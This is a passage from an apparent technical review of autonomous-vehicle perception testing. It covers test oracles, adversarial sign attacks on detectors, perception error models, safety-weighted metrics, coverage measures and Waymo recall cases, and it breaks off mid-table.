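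Other results count against the premise. Two random tracks almost never match to four decimal places, so nearly every random test is new by Xu and colleagues' definition, yet random testing found less than one novel failure in 50 tests, both for parking and on DonkeyCar. The DonkeyCar figure is puzzlingly low, since the final agent failed on 12.8% of the logged tracks. About 64% of Frenilla's tests ended in failure, but its roads were not very new. On average, they were 0.15 from the nearest training road, and Blattner and colleagues treat roads less than 0.2 apart as duplicates. Only 300 of the 1,174 generated roads were more than 0.2 away, and the results don't include a separate failure rate for them.

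Both sets of results make sense if failures cluster in the space of possible tests, as proponents of spreading tests out assume. A scenario close to one that passed will then probably pass too, so novelty is a sensible guide until the search finds its first failure. Scenarios close to that failure will probably fail as well, so testing them is the quickest way to raise the failure count. A novelty-based search gives up some of these easy failures to look for another cluster.

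Novelty-based testing is therefore easier to justify as a way to find more kinds of failure than as a way to find more failures, so a fair comparison has to count kinds of failure. The groups of DonkeyCar failures are one attempt to do this, but Xu and colleagues caution that such groups are only proxies for distinct faults. For example, one weakness in a car's camera network can make it leave the road in two different ways. A developer can check whether failures share a cause by fixing one and rerunning the others, since any that disappear probably had the same cause.

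## When a perception error becomes a danger

Every search described so far needs an oracle, and its results depend on whether the oracle checks the detector's output or the car's behaviour. The two checks often give different results. A detector can miss a pedestrian in dozens of frames without affecting the drive, while missing her in only a few can cause a collision.

### Ten metres and seven frames

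In the crossing at dusk, the car drives at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. Suppose the road is now dry enough for it to brake at 6 m/s², about twice as hard as on the slippery road, and that 0.5 seconds pass between the first detection of the pedestrian and the start of braking. Measured from the front bumper, the car needs

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 23.0 m

If the detector first reports her at 30 metres, the car stops seven metres short of her. If it first reports her at 20 metres, the car has 13.1 metres left when the brakes take hold, and hits her at

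√(13.9² − 2 × 6 × 13.1) = 6.0 m/s

| First detection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 30 m | Stops 7 m short |
| 25 m | Stops 2 m short |
| 22 m | Impact at 13 km/h |
| 20 m | Impact at 22 km/h |
| 15 m | Impact at 35 km/h |
| 10 m | Impact at 45 km/h |

The impact speed rises fastest when the car first detects a pedestrian at just under 23 metres. At ten frames a second, a detector that is one frame too late causes the car to hit her at 15 km/h instead of stopping. But if the detector misses her in every frame between 40 and 30 metres, the car still stops in time.

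Recall doesn't reflect this difference. The car goes from 30 to 20 metres away in about seven frames, so the later detector misses the pedestrian in seven more frames than the earlier one. If the earlier detector misses a parked van across the road in seven frames where the later one finds it, both have the same recall, even though the car with the earlier detector stops and the other hits the pedestrian.

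### The stop-sign study of 2023

By 2023, many researchers had shown that a printed pattern on a stop sign could make a detector miss the sign, and they measured success frame by frame. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2023) tested whether the car would also drive past the sign without stopping.

They picked the most effective published attacks on four detectors, printed the signs at full size and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. From the videos they measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in SVL and randomly removed the sign from the simulator's object list to match the measured rates. The rest of the driving system consisted of a standard tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and ordinary controllers. They ran each setting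 ten times, at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

The most effective attack succeeded on 71.2% of detections, averaged over the distance bands, but none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line at any of the three speeds.

The reason was the tracker, which registered the sign before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and at 15 to 20 metres from the sign, YOLOv3 still detected one of the altered signs in 90.4% of frames. The attacks worked best at longer distances, where a miss does no harm as long as the detector finds the sign in time.

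The 71.2% figure also overstates the pattern's effect. It comes from YOLOv2, an old detector that never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same nine bands, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the pattern added only about five percentage points.

The zero violations are limited evidence, because ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The simulation also removed detections independently in each frame, whereas real misses tend to span consecutive frames, which makes a tracker drop an object.

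Wang and colleagues then gave the attack search a model of the whole vehicle, including its braking distance and tracker, so the search could concentrate on missed detections that affect whether the car stops. Across the combinations of detector and speed at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, the average violation rate rose from 0% to around 70%. For YOLOv5 at 35 mph, it rose from 0% to 100%.

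The improved attack on YOLOv5 succeeded on 62.3% of detections, compared with 71.2% for the YOLOv2 attack that had no effect on the car. Ranking the attacks by component-level success would therefore put the harmless YOLOv2 attack above the dangerous YOLOv5 attack.

Older attacks were not always harmless in the study. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a printed T-shirt that makes detectors miss the person wearing it, an existing attack led to collisions in 47% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 0% for two of the detectors at 25 mph to 100% for YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph. The search that modelled the whole vehicle raised the average to 82%.

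*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of published attacks on sign-recognition systems in commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but they did not carry over to other systems, and overall success was much lower than expected. A likely reason, according to the paper, is "spatial memorization", a common design that keeps a detected sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack would have to prevent detection during the whole approach. The same design could make false signs more troublesome, because a single false detection might persist.

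### Perception error models

When Wang and colleagues removed detections at measured rates, they were using a simple perception error model. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define such a model as an approximation of the sensors and the perception software together:

PEM(W) ≈ W + E

W is the true list of objects, and E is the error that the real system would have made. The planner receives W altered by E.

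A single miss rate is rarely enough to model a detector's errors, because it doesn't measure how long each gap in detection lasts. Suppose two detectors each find a pedestrian in 80% of frames. One misses frames independently, so its gaps last 1.25 frames on average. The other has an 80% chance of missing the pedestrian again after each miss, so its gaps last five frames on average. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, the car travels seven metres during a five-frame gap. An error model therefore needs at least two probabilities, the chance of a detection after a detection and the chance of a detection after a miss.

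Piazzoni and colleagues estimated these probabilities from nuScenes. They ran Apollo's perception software on the dataset's 1,000 recorded scenes and compared its output with the labels. Because distance and obstruction affect detection, they divided the car's surroundings into cells ten metres deep and 30° wide, and sorted the objects in each cell into four levels of visibility. For each combination of cell and visibility level, they estimated the two probabilities and the distribution of errors in distance and angle. Where a cell had few examples, a statistical model pulled its estimates towards those of neighbouring cells.

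They fitted one model for a camera, one for a lidar and one for both sensors together. Apollo then drove with each model in SVL, with 500 runs for every scenario. In the hardest scenario, a pedestrian stepped into the road in front of the car. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model did, but the car could not drive safely with it because its position estimates were so poor that Apollo did not recognise the coming collision.

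Another scenario kept the pedestrian and the fitted error models but added a slower vehicle ahead of the car. All three set-ups were safer, because Apollo drove more slowly with two potential obstacles in view.

An error model is valid only if the car behaves the same way with it as with the real perception system. Piazzoni and colleagues say that properly checking a model fitted to road data requires physical tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier but less convincing. Their model attaches errors only to objects that exist, so it can't test whether the car brakes for phantom objects. It would need recordings made in rain or darkness to represent those conditions.

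Random sampling from such a model shows how the planner handles typical perception errors, and many runs can help a tester estimate how often it fails. But a random sample is unlikely to contain an unusual combination of small errors that makes the planner fail.

### The smallest error that causes a crash

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for such combinations directly. They looked for the sequence of perception errors with the highest possible detection score that still made the car break a driving rule, for example by colliding:

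maximise m(ŷ, y), subject to r(ŷ) < 0

Here y is the true sequence of object lists, ŷ is the sequence the planner receives, m measures perception quality, and r is the driving-rule score, which is negative when the car breaks the rule.

The program first removed one vehicle from the object list for the whole drive. If this caused a collision, the program shortened the period when the vehicle was missing until it found roughly the shortest one that still caused a collision. It then restored some of the missing detections and added small errors in position and direction. It kept a change whenever the perception score improved and the car still crashed.

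Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios in which all the other road users were cars. They scored perception with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mean average precision with errors in the size, position and direction of boxes, among other things. One version of the score also penalised long gaps in a track. With that version, the search found these collisions:

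| Manoeuvre | Missed detections | Correct detections | Mean position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 1 | 383 | 0.12 m |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 2 | 339 | 0.21 m |
| Right turn | 6 | 807 | 0.14 m |
| Following a car that overtakes | 35 | 674 | 0.05 m |
| Following a car in its lane | 63 | 410 | 0.55 m |

Most of the error sequences scored above the 99th percentile of what BEVFusion, a strong camera-lidar detector, achieved on real recordings, so they count as excellent perception by the usual measure. They were also plausible, since an error model fitted to BEVFusion gave them a high likelihood.

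Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system until it drove through every scenario without a collision under 100 random samples from that error model. The search still found failures. A planner that crashes in 1% of cases would get through 100 random samples without a crash more than a third of the time.

It is hard to say how much these failures matter on the road. When Sadeghi and colleagues made small random changes to the error sequences, most of the collisions soon disappeared, so each failure occupies only a small region among the possible errors. Many small regions can still add up to a considerable probability. The researchers could not compute that total, so they could not show whether it was above or below an acceptable limit.

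The individual failures are useful even without a probability, because some revealed weaknesses in the planner that a developer can fix. Sadeghi and colleagues also noticed error sequences that caused failures through the tracker by shifting a vehicle's reported position in successive steps.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

Detection scores can thus overstate or understate the danger. One car stopped even though YOLOv2 missed the stop sign in most frames, while a car whose planner received 383 correct detections and one miss crashed. Recent metrics try to address this by giving more weight to errors that are likely to matter.

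#### Braking demand

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert each error into the effort needed to cope with it. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake if the planner learned of the object in that frame. Their equations reduce to

braking demand = u² / (2d) − a

with

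u = v − w − a·t

d = R − (v − w)·t + a·t² / 2

v is the car's speed, w the object's speed in the same direction, a the object's acceleration, R its distance and t the reaction time. After the reaction time, the closing speed is u and the remaining gap is d. The maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the highest deceleration required in any frame where perception missed the object, capped at 10 m/s².

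The pedestrian in the crossing doesn't move along the road, so w and a are zero and the demand is v² / (2(R − v·t)). With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, it is 4.2 m/s² at 30 metres and 7.4 m/s² at 20 metres. The car can brake at 6 m/s², so it stops in time from 30 metres but not from 20. Kaul and colleagues class demands above 6 m/s² as "imminent".

Multiplying the average braking demand from a phantom object by the time the phantom lasts gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. In one recording, a phantom stayed ahead of the car for 19 seconds. It never required more than gentle braking, but the car would have lost 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) in total.

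This measure can reverse a ranking based on counts. On nuScenes, the lidar detector CenterPoint produced 40,172 phantom car tracks, more than the 36,239 from the older pipeline AB3DMOT. But AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer, and their total speed loss was about 50% higher.

Between 65% and 93% of the errors in the study fell below the thresholds for a critical error. The rest include many false alarms, because the filter that selects possible collisions has no map and can't account for which lane an object is in. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars with a critical MDR were not in the autonomous vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues had no closed-loop results for comparison, and they recommend the metrics for finding errors worth examining, not for certifying safety.

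#### Injury risk

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines object and lane detection in one safety score from 0 to 1. It multiplies the urgency of detecting each object by the severity of a possible collision. Severity comes from accident statistics and depends on speed and, for pedestrians, on age. The most serious case gets 16 times the normal weight, so good detections elsewhere can't easily outweigh it.

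In one of their examples, a car approaches an intersection without detecting a vehicle coming from the left. As the two get closer, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other objects.

The choice of severity levels can produce odd results at low speed. Suppose a car driving at 20 km/h fails to detect a 40-year-old pedestrian right in front of it, and nobody else is nearby. The accident model gives about a 21% chance of death or serious injury. Because this is below 50%, the method treats the case as harmless to the pedestrian, and the object score is about 0.83, which counts as "very good" on the paper's scale.

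Gamerdinger and colleagues tested their metric on 159 simulated accident scenarios, using statistical models in place of real detectors. They showed that the metric gives different results from standard metrics, but did not test whether it predicts collisions better.

#### Boxes that are too far away

The strongest validation so far concerns the position of the bounding box. A planner that receives a box two metres beyond the real vehicle may brake too late, while a box two metres too close makes the ride somewhat less comfortable. Standard overlap measures score the two errors the same.

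In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), Liao, Cheng and colleagues use a metric they first proposed in *USC* (2022). A predicted box scores well if it covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no further away than the object. They average this score with NDS and call the result NDS-USC.

One study compared detectors' scores with the resulting collision rates in closed-loop simulation. The absolute correlation was 0.70 for mean average precision, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for NDS-USC. The safety part of NDS-USC reached only 0.81 alone, so it works best when added to NDS. These correlations depend on the simulated vehicle and its planner.

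The choice of metric can also change how much a new sensor appears to help. Liao and colleagues tested a system that combines the car's lidar with roadside lidar. For objects visible from the car, the extra sensor raised mean average precision from 57.0% to 67.5%. A safety-weighted version of the metric rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%, because the combined system tended to place vehicles slightly too far from the car.

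Liao and colleagues also trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, to pay more attention to the near side of objects. Its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, while its NDS fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%. A developer selecting models by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. But these collision rates come from planned paths on recorded drives, so they don't measure how the model would drive in a closed loop.

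### A forgiving planner

System-level oracles measure what people care about, which is whether the drive is safe. Most perception errors never affect the drive, so a low detection score does not necessarily mean that passengers or pedestrians are in danger. Piazzoni and colleagues add that no perception metric can suit every planner, because planners have different requirements. One planner may react badly to phantom objects but cope well with misclassified ones, while another does the opposite. The only reliable way to find out how a planner will respond to a perception system's errors is to run the two together.

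The objection is that a pass then also depends on the planner. Suppose the planner slows to 30 km/h beside parked cars. With the same brakes and delay, the car needs only 10 metres to stop, so it passes the test even if the detector first reports the pedestrian at 12 metres. If a later update makes the planner take the same street at 50 km/h, the car hits her at 41 km/h, even though the detector hasn't changed.

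Wang and colleagues' results include an example of this masking, in which strong braking made a weakness in the detector harmless. At 35 mph, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s². When they limited braking to 3.4 m/s², the same attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one set of tracker settings and 50% with another. The lower limit increased the braking distance from about 20 metres to 36, and the detector almost never found the altered sign beyond 30 metres.

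Repeating system-level tests after every change is sound practice, but it works only if the tests include the right scenarios. A search guided by collisions may discard a scenario in which the old planner stopped comfortably. If developers then rerun only the scenarios that once ended in a crash, they won't test the crossing beside the parked cars.

Component-level oracles would have flagged the late detection from the start, but also thousands of errors that wouldn't cause an accident with any reasonable planner. Developers have limited time to fix errors, and the SparseDrive experiment suggests that a better average detection score doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions.

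A more practical solution is to base perception requirements on the least forgiving planner the developer intends to allow. Suppose the developer allows speeds up to 50 km/h on this street, a delay of up to 0.6 seconds and braking of at least 5 m/s². The stopping distance is then up to 27.6 metres, so the detector must report a pedestrian at 28 metres or more. A first detection at 24 metres fails, even though today's car would stop a metre short of the pedestrian. The requirement remains valid as long as later versions stay within these limits.

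Besides distance, such requirements need to limit the longest gap in a track and the error in position, since the camera in Piazzoni and colleagues' experiment detected the pedestrian often enough but put her in the wrong place. Even these limits may not be enough. The left turn that Sadeghi and colleagues found had one missed detection and an average position error of 12 centimetres, which would probably be within any realistic limits. The planner therefore needs its own test to check that it drives safely with every combination of errors that the requirements permit. No test can try every combination, but a search for the smallest harmful error can show where the planner becomes unsafe.

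### Matching the oracle to the claim

| Claim | Suitable oracle |
|---|---|
| This version of the car avoids collisions in the tested scenarios | A system-level oracle in closed-loop tests, with the actual perception software and planner |
| The detector is good enough for any planner within stated limits | A component-level oracle with requirements for first detection, gaps and position error |
| The planner copes with the detector's usual errors | A system-level oracle with a validated perception error model |
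| The planner copes with all errors within the requirements | A system-level oracle with an adversarial search over perception errors, which can disprove the claim but not prove it |
| One detector is safer than another | A safety-weighted metric to screen them, then closed-loop tests with the intended planner |
| A certain condition makes the detector worse | A component-level oracle, compared with the same scene without that condition |

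HazGT's component-level results support only the last of these claims.

A closed-loop test with simulated sensors can provide evidence for several rows at once if the tester records the distance at first detection, the longest gap in tracking, the position error and the car's closest approach for each run. If the car stops but the detection came too late, the run counts as a pass for this version of the car and a failure for the detector. The developer can then fix the detector before a new planner makes the fault dangerous.

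## What test coverage measures

An oracle judges one run at a time. A developer with thousands of passes and failures still has to say how much of the possible driving they represent, and usually answers with a coverage figure. Coverage is a fraction:

coverage = items on a list that at least one test exercised / all items on the list

*WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for testing in simulators built on world models, calculates this fraction for several properties of a run, such as the type of interaction and the outcome. Repeating a case does not raise the fraction, so a thousand crossings in drizzle count the same as one.

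A coverage percentage means little unless the reader knows which scenario classes it counts. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) measured coverage over 113,767 short segments of simulated driving. When the classes distinguished little more than the road and its fixed structures, the first 12,233 segments covered all of them. Under the full classification, all 113,767 segments together covered 26% of the classes.

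The numerator counts every test that has run, whether the car passed or failed. It may even include runs that tested nothing. Suppose the car has already stopped behind a bus when a pedestrian crosses in heavy rain. The run counts toward coverage of "heavy rain" and "pedestrian", although the car would have stood still even if the detector had missed her. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) give the example of a green light that the car can drive through without changing speed, so both careful and reckless driving could pass the test. They want every test to force a visible change in the car's behavior.

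### Six lists to count against

| Denominator | What 100% would mean | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-list entries | Every listed condition appeared in a test | Conditions nobody listed, and most combinations |
| Parameter combinations | Every combination of the chosen values ran | Values in between, and parameters nobody chose |
| ODD conditions | Every listed road type, kind of weather and speed range appeared | Objects and events within those conditions |
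| Situations or scene graphs | Every listed arrangement of road users occurred | Whatever the description omits, often light and appearance |
| Feature-map cells | Every cell holds at least one run | Other features, and differences within a cell |
| Neurons | Every neuron became active at least once | Whether the output was correct |

Coverage of parameter combinations depends on which parameters the tester includes, although it looks like the most rigorous of these measures because the tester can count the combinations exactly. A tester who runs all 100,000 concrete scenarios of the crossing at dusk has 100% coverage. Adding the sun's direction as a parameter with ten values makes a million scenarios, and the same runs cover 10% of them.

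Feature maps have the opposite problem, since some cells are impossible to fill. No car takes a hairpin bend at 100 km/h, so a map of speed against bend sharpness will always have empty cells. If 60 of 100 cells contain a run and the tester excludes 25 of the empty ones as unreachable, coverage rises from 60% to 80% without another test. Excluding them may be correct, but each exclusion has to be justified.

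Situation coverage measures how many of the circumstances a vehicle can meet are included in its tests, regardless of how its software is structured. Proma and Alexander (2023) explain why this matters with the example of a courier robot that meets two people with a sheet of glass between them. The robot recognises both people but mistakes the glass for a gap and may drive into it. A tester who derives tests from the robot's components might never include the glass, because no component deals with it.

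A scene graph is one way to record such situations so that a program can count them. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, make every road user a node and connect two nodes if one road user leads, follows, drives beside or comes towards the other. Their program finds these relations by tracing the lanes between road users, up to 100 metres for a vehicle ahead. It leaves out links that others already imply, so in a queue of three cars it connects the first to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third. The tester then defines small "archetype" graphs, such as two cars in one lane with a third in the next, and the program searches for each archetype in the larger graphs of recorded or simulated scenes.

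The method can handle any number of road users, unlike a fixed table of parameters. It has a serious gap for perception, because the standard nodes hold only lane, position, speed and type. A pedestrian in a black coat at dusk and one in a white coat at noon therefore produce the same graph. Users can add attributes, but they then have to choose parameters, as they would for a fixed table.

Some tools merge several coverage figures into one. *WM-Cov* takes a weighted average of coverage for single properties and for pairs of properties. If coverage were 90% for single properties and 40% for pairs, equal weights would give 65%, and a weight of 0.8 on single properties would give 80%. Readers need the separate figures because the merged one doesn't show how few pairs the tests reached.

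### Seventy conditions, two at a time

According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, developers usually collect coverage for one factor at a time, or for interactions of at most two or three. The limit is due to the number of combinations. With five levels for each of HazGT's 70 conditions, every pair of conditions has 25 combinations.

| What the tester counts | Without levels | With five levels each |
|---|---|---|
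| Single conditions | 70 | 350 |
| Pairs | 2,415 | 60,375 |
| Triples | 54,740 | 6,842,500 |

At one ten-second run per combination, testing all the pairs would take a week on one machine, and testing all the triples would take more than two years.

Combinatorial testing shortens this by covering many pairs in the same test. Take three conditions that are either on or off. They make eight possible scenes, but four are enough to cover every pair:

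| Test | Rain | Low sun | Black coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Four tests can cover all four on/off combinations of any two conditions among rain, low sun and a black coat. Testers call this 2-way coverage, and t-way coverage means covering every combination of any t conditions. These four tests never combine rain, low sun and a black coat, so they would miss a failure that needs all three.

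The saving grows with the number of conditions. A single test that sets all 70 conditions covers one combination of levels for each of the 2,415 pairs. Each pair has 25 combinations, so at least 25 tests are necessary. A test with random levels covers, on average, 1/25 of the combinations not yet covered, so some test must cover at least that many. A program that always picks such a test covers every combination within 270 tests. By the same argument, covering all combinations of three conditions takes fewer than 2,000 tests instead of 6.8 million.

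All this assumes that a few conditions are enough to cause a failure, and that the failure then appears regardless of the other conditions. Good evidence supports the first assumption for ordinary software. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a server and a NASA database, and found that most needed only one or two conditions and none needed more than six.

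Pairwise testing suits perception less well. Conditions can cancel each other out, like the black coat against a bright sky. Putting many conditions in one scene also produces absurd scenes. If one of the five levels means "absent", a test with random levels has on average 56 of the 70 hazards active. The detector would probably fail, and the tester couldn't tell which hazards were responsible. A tester who allows at most ten active hazards per scene covers at most 45 active pairs in each test, and needs at least 859 tests to cover the 38,640 combinations in which both hazards are present. That number is still manageable for a detector tested alone.

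Testing a parameter at a few levels also assumes that those levels represent the values between them. Five levels of rain may be enough, because detection tends to get gradually worse as rain gets heavier. But five evenly spaced sun directions are 72° apart, and the sun is behind the pedestrian only within a range of a few degrees, so a suite could cover every pair of levels without ever testing that case.

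### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Software testers have long measured the share of a program's lines that their tests run, because a line that never runs may hide a bug. In 2017 Pei and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks with DeepXplore, a tool that measures the share of neurons that tests activate. The analogy is weak because a line of code usually has a purpose that someone can check, whereas a neuron contributes a little to many outputs and can be active for both right and wrong answers. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues reported that increasing neuron coverage led to tests that found fewer defects and used less natural images.

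SimsV's neuron score did no better on Apollo, and it also depended on a chosen threshold. Pham and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its mean output exceeded 0.1, and they pooled all the frames of a run. A higher threshold could lower the percentage of active neurons for the same network and scenes.

Later measures describe the world around the car, and the evidence for them is better. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) combines the sensor readings with the area the car could physically reach at its current speed. Two scenes count as the same if they differ only outside that area, where nothing can affect the car yet. In a study of two vehicles in two simulators, coverage by this measure correlated strongly and positively with the number of crashes found. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) reports that its measures of a test suite's diversity and coverage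 also correlate strongly with the bugs the suite exposed in simulation. Its method plots the suite on a two-dimensional map, where a tester can see the empty regions.

These results make scene-level coverage a sensible way to choose between test suites, but are weaker support for trusting a car that has passed one. As in the study of road diversity, differences in test suite size can inflate such correlations. *PhysCov* also works with the geometry of the surroundings, which doesn't distinguish a black coat from a white one. And a correlation with the faults that tests found doesn't show how many faults they missed.

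Planting faults in the software avoids that last difficulty, because the tester knows how many there are. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander set up such an experiment for situation coverage on a simple simulated vehicle, and noted that hardly anyone had studied how effective situation coverage is. Proma and Alexander were still calling for more empirical research in 2023.

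A pass on one covered item also may not predict how the car will do on similar items. Suppose the car passes a crossing test that starts with the pedestrian 60 metres away. Halfway through, she is 30 metres away and the car is braking. A tester would like to assume that the car would also pass a test that starts from that moment. Li and colleagues call this property determinacy and argue that coverage criteria rely on it. They also describe rationality, which means that a car that passes a hard test will pass easier ones. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested did not have these properties. For such a system, one pass per cell is weak evidence about the rest of the cell, so a tester needs several runs in each.

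### Estimating what is still unseen

Coverage counts the items that tests have reached. Two old results from probability theory help with the ones they haven't.

The coupon-collector argument is named after people who collect a set of cards by buying sealed packets. If there are N kinds and each is equally likely, the expected number of packets needed for a full set is

N · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

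For 70 conditions this comes to about 338 random tests, against 70 for a tester who works through the list. The first 35 conditions take about 48 random tests, while the last one alone takes 70 on average, so a team whose coverage rises quickly in the first week should expect the growth to slow.

Real conditions are not equally likely, so random drives take much longer to cover them all. A condition that occurs in one drive in 10,000 takes 10,000 random drives on average to appear. In one classification of the simulated drives in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three quarters of all segments, and the other 160 shared the remaining 28,647.

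A coupon collector has to know N. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, works without it:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all observations

The reasoning is that kinds seen only once were, until very recently, unseen. If there are many of them, more are probably waiting.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer samples scenarios at random from the operational profile until the detector has failed 200 times, and engineers sort the failures by triggering condition.

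| Times seen | Kinds of failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 8 | 8 |
| Twice | 5 | 10 |
| Three times or more | 17 | 182 |

The estimate is 8/200, so about 4% of future failures will have a cause that is not among the 30 kinds found so far. It doesn't measure how often the detector fails or how many kinds are missing. There could be one missing kind that makes up 4% of failures or forty that make up 0.1% each, and any of them could be deadly.

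The formula needs random, independent observations from the same source, which an adversarial search is designed not to produce. If somebody adds 800 collisions from such a search, all of them variations on the drizzle failure, the estimate drops to 8/1,000, or 0.8%, although nobody has learned anything about unseen causes. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers classify failures. If they file all eight rare failures under "poor light" along with dozens of others, it falls to zero.

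### Sixteen collisions with gates and chains

A documented failure is a harder test of these lists. In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Waymo's robotaxis. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) cites 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, and no injuries. Some cars hit parked vehicles or objects such as gates and chains. A month later, NHTSA wrote in its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several of the cars had hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

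Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers seven collisions with chains or gates that NHTSA had listed and nine more that Waymo reported, all between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo attributes them to how the software detected the object or how it responded to the detection, but lists the cause as "NR" (not reported), so the number of perception failures among the sixteen is unknown. Waymo had updated every car by the end of 2024, and NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action, as Reuters reported in *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

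A chain across a driveway resembles the glass in front of the courier robot. The posts are easy to see, and the space between them looks like a way through. It is unclear whether any of the six denominators would have included the chain.

| Denominator | Would it have contained the chain? |
|---|---|
| Hazard-list entries | Only if an analyst wrote down "chain" or "thin barrier" |
| Parameter combinations | Only if one parameter describes barriers across the lane |
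| ODD conditions | Perhaps, under traffic control devices; "private driveway" could count as covered without any chain |
| Scene graphs | No, if nodes are road users and lanes; the driveway has the same graph with and without the chain |
| Feature-map cells | No, if the axes are rain and sun height; every cell can fill up without a chain |
| Neurons | No; every neuron can become active on other images |

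The ODD row depends on how "traffic control device" is defined. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA included gates and chains that control traffic on private property, as well as the signs, signals and road markings most people would think of. Only a developer who used this wider definition would have had chains on the list of items to cover.

A hazard list is most likely to include the chain, since an analyst can add it in a minute and the field study of the road sweeper already mentioned a thin rod sticking out into the road. But if the entry is called "gate", a tester might tick it after one run with a solid white barrier, which has little in common with a thin, sagging chain at dusk.

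The filing also gives a reason not to blame the list. According to Waymo, its own safety processes had identified collisions with chains and gates as an area for improvement before the investigation began, and software updates were already in progress. The company knew about the hazard by then, but its cars kept hitting such barriers until the updates were out. Even with a full list and every test completed, coverage would have been the same before and after the updates, because it doesn't measure whether anyone has fixed the problems the tests found.

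Counting pairs would not have helped with the chain, which can cause a collision on its own, but it might have helped with a later problem. In July 2026, Waymo filed another recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The company says the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A test with only a construction zone could expose the first fault, but exposing the second requires another hazard in the same scene.

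### What a high percentage is worth

The main objection to coverage is that it measures what the tests exercised, not how much risk remains. If two cars are each tested in 69 of 70 conditions, and one misses low sun while the other misses an animal carrying goods, both score 98.6% even though the gaps are hardly comparable in risk. Estimating the probability of failure from these gaps requires knowing how often each condition occurs and how often the car fails in it, and coverage measures neither.

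Aiming for even coverage can also misplace effort. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares testing every category equally with testing in proportion to real traffic, for a system that fails in only one category. Equal testing does better when that category is rare on the road and worse when it is common. If rain is one of 70 equally tested categories, it gets 1.4% of the tests. Where it rains more often than that, a fault that appears only in rain would have fewer chances to show up in testing than in the same amount of ordinary driving.

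Despite these limits, coverage can show where a car has not been tested. If a cell is empty, a developer who says the car is safe in those conditions needs another reason for saying so. Without a declared list of conditions, a search program tends to concentrate its runs where failures are easy to find, and nobody notices which conditions it neglects. Coverage is much more useful for challenging a safety claim than for supporting one. Coverage of 40% is a good reason to hold back a release, but even at 100% the developer still has to look at the test results to judge whether the car is safe.

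This works only if developers are willing to add to the list. Suppose a team has covered all 70 of its conditions when it reads about the Waymo recall and adds "chain across a driveway". Its coverage drops from 100% to 98.6%, although the car is as safe as before. A manager who rewards a high percentage gives the team a reason to leave such conditions off the list.

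## Whether simulated results hold on the road

Coverage percentages, collision counts and detection distances from a simulator describe a simulated car. To apply them to a real car, a developer has to show that the simulator reproduces whatever each conclusion depends on. For example, a simulator can be accurate enough for choosing between two detectors but not for predicting how often either will miss a pedestrian.

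### Five claims about a simulator

If someone films the crossing at dusk on a real street and rebuilds that street in a simulator, the developer could make any of five claims about the match between the simulation and the real street.

| Claim | How to check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The images look alike | Compare real and simulated frames of the same view | Whether the detector reacts to differences that people overlook |
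| The outputs agree | Run the detector on both frames and compare the boxes | Whether they agree for the same reason |
| The detector relies on the same evidence | Compare which pixels its output depends on | Whether the whole car behaves the same way |
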